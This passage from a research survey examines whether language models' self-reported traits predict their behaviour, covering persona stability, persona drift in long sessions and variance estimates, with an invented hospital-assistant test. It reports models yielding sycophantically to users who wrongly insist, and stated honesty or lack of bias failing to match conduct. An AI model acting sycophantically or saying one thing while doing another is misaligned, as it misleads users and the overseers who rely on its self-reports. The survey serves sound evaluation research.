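Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the models could no longer see their earlier answers. In a further test, they also gave the models 30 personas. The table shows how well answers about the specific act predicted behaviour.

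| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

In separate conversations, most of the link remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. Individual models also differed widely. Over all the tasks, the link fell from .75 to .65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from .72 to −.14 for Qwen3 235B. Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive link.

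The negative correlations for bias mean that the more firmly a model said it would judge without bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this expected, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they report that people's stated and implicit attitudes usually correlate at around .15 to .25, so a correlation of −.59 would be unusual in people.

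They propose two causes for the links they found. One is a stable state, left by training, that shapes both what a model says and what it does. The other is priming, in which an earlier question, such as whether to defer to other people, stays in the conversation and works like a weak instruction. To tell these apart, they checked whether a model behaved the same way with and without the questionnaire in the conversation. Its behaviour in the two cases correlated .98 for bias, .45 for honesty and .41 for risk-taking, but −.02 for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy still correlated .59, so the change was mainly in their behaviour.

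A model whose word associations hardly ever change may be steady in nothing else, so this kind of stability looks more like one of Doris's local traits than a broad trait. Kocielnik and colleagues also call the honesty result provisional, because its two policies are not opposites and this prevented them from running one of their main checks. All the tasks were brief, and the newest of these models date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

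The personas made self-reports steadier from one conversation to another in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but they did not make behaviour match those reports or restore the link between the two in any model that had lost it. This is compatible with the previous section's evidence that instructions can change conduct drastically. Those instructions described characters who would do harmful things, or spelled out a trait, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues chose personas that differed in occupation, background and personality. The persona of a retired carpenter may provide a fairly definite basis for a model's self-description without indicating how many cards the model should turn over.

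The hospital should therefore test the assistant with pushy customers in fresh conversations. If the hospital first asked the assistant how it would behave, the answer would be little guide to what it does later, and the question could temporarily change its behaviour. Self-reports may still help in choosing between models, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that differences in what models said went along with differences in what they did.

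### The earlier evidence of a gap

In 2024, Seungbeen Lee and colleagues published TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and concluded that models have distinct and consistent personalities. But choosing the option that describes a helpful act is closer to a self-report than to helping someone.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) directly compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 models trained to follow instructions, using much the same tasks. This training had made the models' personality scores steadier and more coherent. Yet only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

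The second figure is more damaging than the first. If traits had weak but real effects, as they do in people, few of the associations would reach significance, but most of those that did should have the right sign. However, Han and colleagues also looked for associations within each model, across 27 combinations of instructions, randomness and repeated runs. This is a bit like asking whether Nadia takes more risks at cards on days when she describes herself as more outgoing. The human findings are mostly about whether outgoing people take more risks than others, and either could be true without the other.

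Han and colleagues also gave the models an agreeable persona. They could easily tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had the persona, but its sycophancy was a weak and inconsistent indicator. They found the same pattern with a self-controlled persona and risk-taking. They asked broad questions separately from the tasks, which the later study found to be the least favourable combination. Their results are therefore good evidence against using a Big Five questionnaire to predict a model's conduct, but some of what a model says about itself could still be informative.

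### New circumstances and new wording

A persona-driven model's answers to a personality questionnaire can change with the situation described to it, whereas people's answers are fairly steady. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 39,240 records by giving a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems before and after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had gone through one of six life events. On a scale that goes up to 60, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points after an imaginary divorce and its neuroticism rose by 11.6.

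Yu and colleagues conclude that life events change models' personalities far more than people's. The comparison is shaky because the human figures come from people who had lived through such events, while the researchers instructed the model to take the event into account. A model that then describes itself as sadder is following those instructions. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The text reports falls of more than 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4 after a divorce, but a summary table shows an average change for the model almost as small as the human one.

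However, the divorce did not change which persona ranked higher in extraversion. When Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be high or low in extraversion, it scored 52.5 and 20.9 respectively. The divorce lowered the high score by about 3 points and raised the low score by less than 1, so the gap shrank from about 32 points to about 28. By rank order, the usual standard in the person–situation debate, the personas were very consistent, at least in how they described themselves. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the personas also behaved differently from each other.

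Rewording the questions is a smaller intervention. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded a Big Five questionnaire in three ways, for instance by describing a person and asking how much the respondent resembled them. Four models each completed every version 100 times. Their average conscientiousness scores, out of 60, were as follows:

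| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 56.4 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.6 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 45.8 |

The third rewording raised Llama's score by 10 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 6, which are large changes for a rewording that was not supposed to alter the meaning. Even so, DeepSeek and GPT-4o always scored higher than the two small models. ChatGLM's low score on the second rewording is partly due to questions it refused to answer.

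Wang and colleagues also tested 60 people twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of .72 to .93 between the two occasions. They conclude that models are much less stable than people. But they measured people's stability with a correlation and the models' with the variance of repeated scores, which can't be compared without conversion. If people's scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 8 points, a retest correlation of .90 implies that each person's score has a chance variance of (1 − .90) × 64, or 6.4. On the original questionnaire, GPT-4o's variances ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 and Llama's from 8.4 to 11.9. So GPT-4o, the large model, may well have been steadier than a typical person, and Llama, the small one, less steady. The comparison still favours the models, because people's scores could also change with what happened to them in the two weeks between tests.

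### Drift in long conversations

A persona that stays consistent under rewording may still fade as a conversation goes on. Researchers call this failure of temporal stability persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and others (2024) found drift within eight rounds of conversation between two copies of Llama 2 70B. It also cites work by Baltaji and others in which telling models to debate made their personas less stable.

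*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes two possible causes of drift besides fading attention to the instructions. Models may lack anything like the human ability to concentrate harder when distractions increase, and training that rewards agreeable answers may shift a persona towards whatever the user seems to want. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes.

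The direction of drift matters too. Some models gradually forget the behaviour a user asked for and go back to their usual manner. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, by contrast, it was the usual Assistant character that gave way. Some measures cannot distinguish the two. *SPASM* (2026), for example, repeatedly asks a persona about its concerns, feelings and motives, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

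drift at turn *t* = distance between the answer at turn *t* and the first answer

This is a useful warning that something has changed. But two answers to the same question will differ somewhat even at the start of a conversation, so researchers need to know how far apart such answers normally are before they call a larger distance drift.

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines agents in long coding sessions, with up to 1,500 steps in one test. Drift varied greatly across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Neither a model's developer nor whether it reasons at length before answering was enough to predict its drift. The changes mostly affected how the models spoke and what they said about their identity,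 so they do not show that the models' code got worse.

In long sessions, software often replaces older text with a summary to save space. If accumulated text causes drift, this should restore the persona, but *ContextEcho* reports that it does not do so reliably. The summary may carry over the session's tone. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) before the next question moved every model back towards its usual manner of speaking. Similarly, someone who returns to the office after a long site visit may start to talk like an office worker again, though the model's only surroundings are the text.

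### How much of the variation comes from the persona

Published estimates of a persona's influence differ widely. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports and 90% in observers' ratings, while differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for about 7%. *Measure what Matters* (2025) used situational judgement tests, in which the model decides how to respond to a described situation. In those tests, the persona accounted for about 4% of the variance and the situation for 39%.

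These figures don't really conflict. *Stable Personas* mostly repeated the same conditions, so little besides the persona could produce differences, and it measured something close to temporal stability. The situational tests put personas into scenarios that call for very different answers.

The situation part does not affect rank, so it can be left out. The persona's share is then .0375/.61, and a persona's score in one scenario should correlate only about .06 with its score in another. The correlation for Newcomb's boys at summer camp was .14. But averaging over many scenarios raises the correlation. The formula that supported Epstein's case gives about .77 between the average over 50 scenarios and the average over another 50. A developer could therefore learn quite reliably which persona is more cautious overall and still have almost no idea which will be more cautious with the next customer.

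Nobody knows what makes up the remaining 57% of the variance in the situational tests. It could be noise, but it could also include stable if–then patterns, such as a persona being firm with doctors and soft with parents. *Measure what Matters* acknowledges that its calculation leaves any such patterns in the remainder. A different kind of test suggests that noise can be large. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared three texts written by each persona and found that the persona accounted for 17 to 51% of the variance in language features, depending on the model. Chance differences between the texts accounted for the rest.

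More consistency is not always better if the aim is to imitate people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) notes that in Fleeson's research, differences between people typically account for only 20 to 40% of the variance in momentary behaviour. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) suggests that a model may be adjusting as people do when it expresses one personality differently in different settings. The comparison is fair only if the same adjustments recur in the same settings, as they do in a person's if–then pattern.

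Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, looked for such recurring patterns by comparing simulated people with real ones. Personas with a fixed written profile behaved almost the same in every situation, and were much more consistent than real people. They also tried a design in which the situation first selects an identity, such as parent or employee, and the model then acts it out. This came closer to real people on all five traits, but no system they tested showed more than a trace of the patterns that distinguish one real person from another.

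Harry and Feng argue that this is a limit of the design, and offer a proof, under two assumptions, that no fixed profile can reproduce a person's way of responding to situations. This seems too strong as a general claim. A profile could include the rule that Nadia is punctual when other people are waiting for her and late otherwise, and a model could follow that rule without the profile changing. The more practical difficulty is that hardly anyone knows enough such rules about a person to write them down.

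### The experiment that would settle more

To measure the effects of persona and situation separately, researchers need to put several personas into several situations and repeat each combination. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It combines six personality conditions, three roles and three styles of expression, in English and Japanese. Another model then judges which Big Five traits the character expresses. This can show whether an instruction to be extraverted works better in one role than in another. But the judge rates how the character comes across in dialogue, so it could miss a model that sounds cautious while doing something reckless.

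Suppose instead that the hospital tests three personas for its assistant. In each conversation, a doctor or a worried parent wrongly insists that the assistant has made a mistake. The hospital runs two batches of new conversations for each combination of persona and user. The invented figures below show the percentage of conversations in each batch in which the assistant gives in.

| Persona | Doctor | Parent | Average |
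|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist | 36, 44 | 16, 24 | 30 |
| Shop assistant | 34, 42 | 38, 46 | 40 |
| Trainee | 56, 64 | 36, 44 | 50 |
| Average | 46 | 34 | 40 |

The shop assistant's first batch with doctors is 34, and the overall average is 40. The shop assistant's own average is also 40, so the persona part is 0. Doctors get their way 6 points more often than average, so we would expect 46. The shop assistant's two batches with doctors average only 38, so the interaction is −8. The first batch is 4 below that average, and this −4 is noise.

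The first step in estimating how large each part is in general is to calculate the variance of each set of averages or leftovers. These variances are too high because averages over a few batches still contain some noise, and averages over a few situations contain some of the interaction. The third column removes this excess.

| Part | Variance before correction | Excess | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
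| Noise, V(*E*) | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Interaction, V(*PS*) | 96 | 16 | 80 |
| Persona, V(*P*) | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| Situation, V(*S*) | 72 | 32 | 40 |

The formulas from the first section then give

*r* across situations = 52 / (52 + 80 + 32) = .32

*r* when a situation recurs = (52 + 80) / (52 + 80 + 32) = .80

With one batch per combination, the hospital could not have separated the interaction (80) from the noise (32). If these two values were swapped, the correlation across situations would still be .32, but the correlation on recurrence would drop to .51. With the original values, the hospital can use the pattern it found, for example by not letting the trainee persona deal with doctors, whereas with the values swapped, much of the apparent pattern would be gone next month.

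Six combinations are far too few for reliable estimates, so a real test would need dozens of personas and situations. Each repetition should also use new wording. If developers turn a model's randomness almost off, it will usually give the same reply to the same words. Noise would then look negligible, even if the persona didn't hold up with a slightly different customer. The situations should also involve different kinds of task. *More Than Just Style* (2026) separates tasks in which a model interprets a situation, decides alone, or decides while interacting with others, and a persona might affect only one of these.

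Researchers should run the same personas on several models, because otherwise they can't tell whether the shop assistant's softness towards parents comes from the persona or the model. As with people's if–then patterns, they should also test any pattern they find on situations they had set aside.

### Are human measures the right ones?

One objection to much of this research is that a questionnaire written for people may measure something else in a model. A person who agrees that she is talkative is remembering, however imperfectly, times when she talked. A model has no such past, and may recognise which answers usually go together. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) supports this objection. In models' answers to a standard Big Five questionnaire, the trait a question belonged to explained about half the variance. When the researchers instead calculated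 how likely the models were to produce different responses to everyday scenarios, responses that expressed the same value or trait no longer went together.

Single answers are unreliable too. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that when exactly the same question was repeated, models gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. Averaging over many questions reduces this unreliability, but it doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing.

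The objection is strong against studies that only use questionnaires, such as that of Yu and colleagues. It is weaker against findings about behaviour, because a model that drops its answer when a user objects has done so whatever its personality scores mean. But the behavioural tasks were also designed for people. A model has no money to lose at cards, so its choices there may be poor evidence of how it would handle a hospital's budget. The best solution is to test the behaviour one cares about directly.

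A second objection comes from Mischel's evidence. Traits predict single acts poorly in people, so it is unfair to call a model incoherent because its Big Five scores also predict single acts poorly. Kocielnik and colleagues accept this point, so they added questions about specific acts.

Low human correlations do not explain all of their results, however. With 54 set-ups, a true correlation of .20 should reach significance about three times in ten. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 88 combinations of model, task and trait, and found one significant correlation in the expected direction, where there should have been around 27 if models were like people in this respect.

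The comparison is within a single model, so if the model's extraversion score hardly changes between set-ups, there is little variation for behaviour in the card game to correlate with. This is a reasonable defence of the Big Five questionnaires, because none of these studies tested them across a large and varied set of personas in separate conversations. It is a weaker defence of the questions about specific acts. When Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 personas, answers to those questions became more varied in half of the combinations of model and task, but behaviour still did not follow them.
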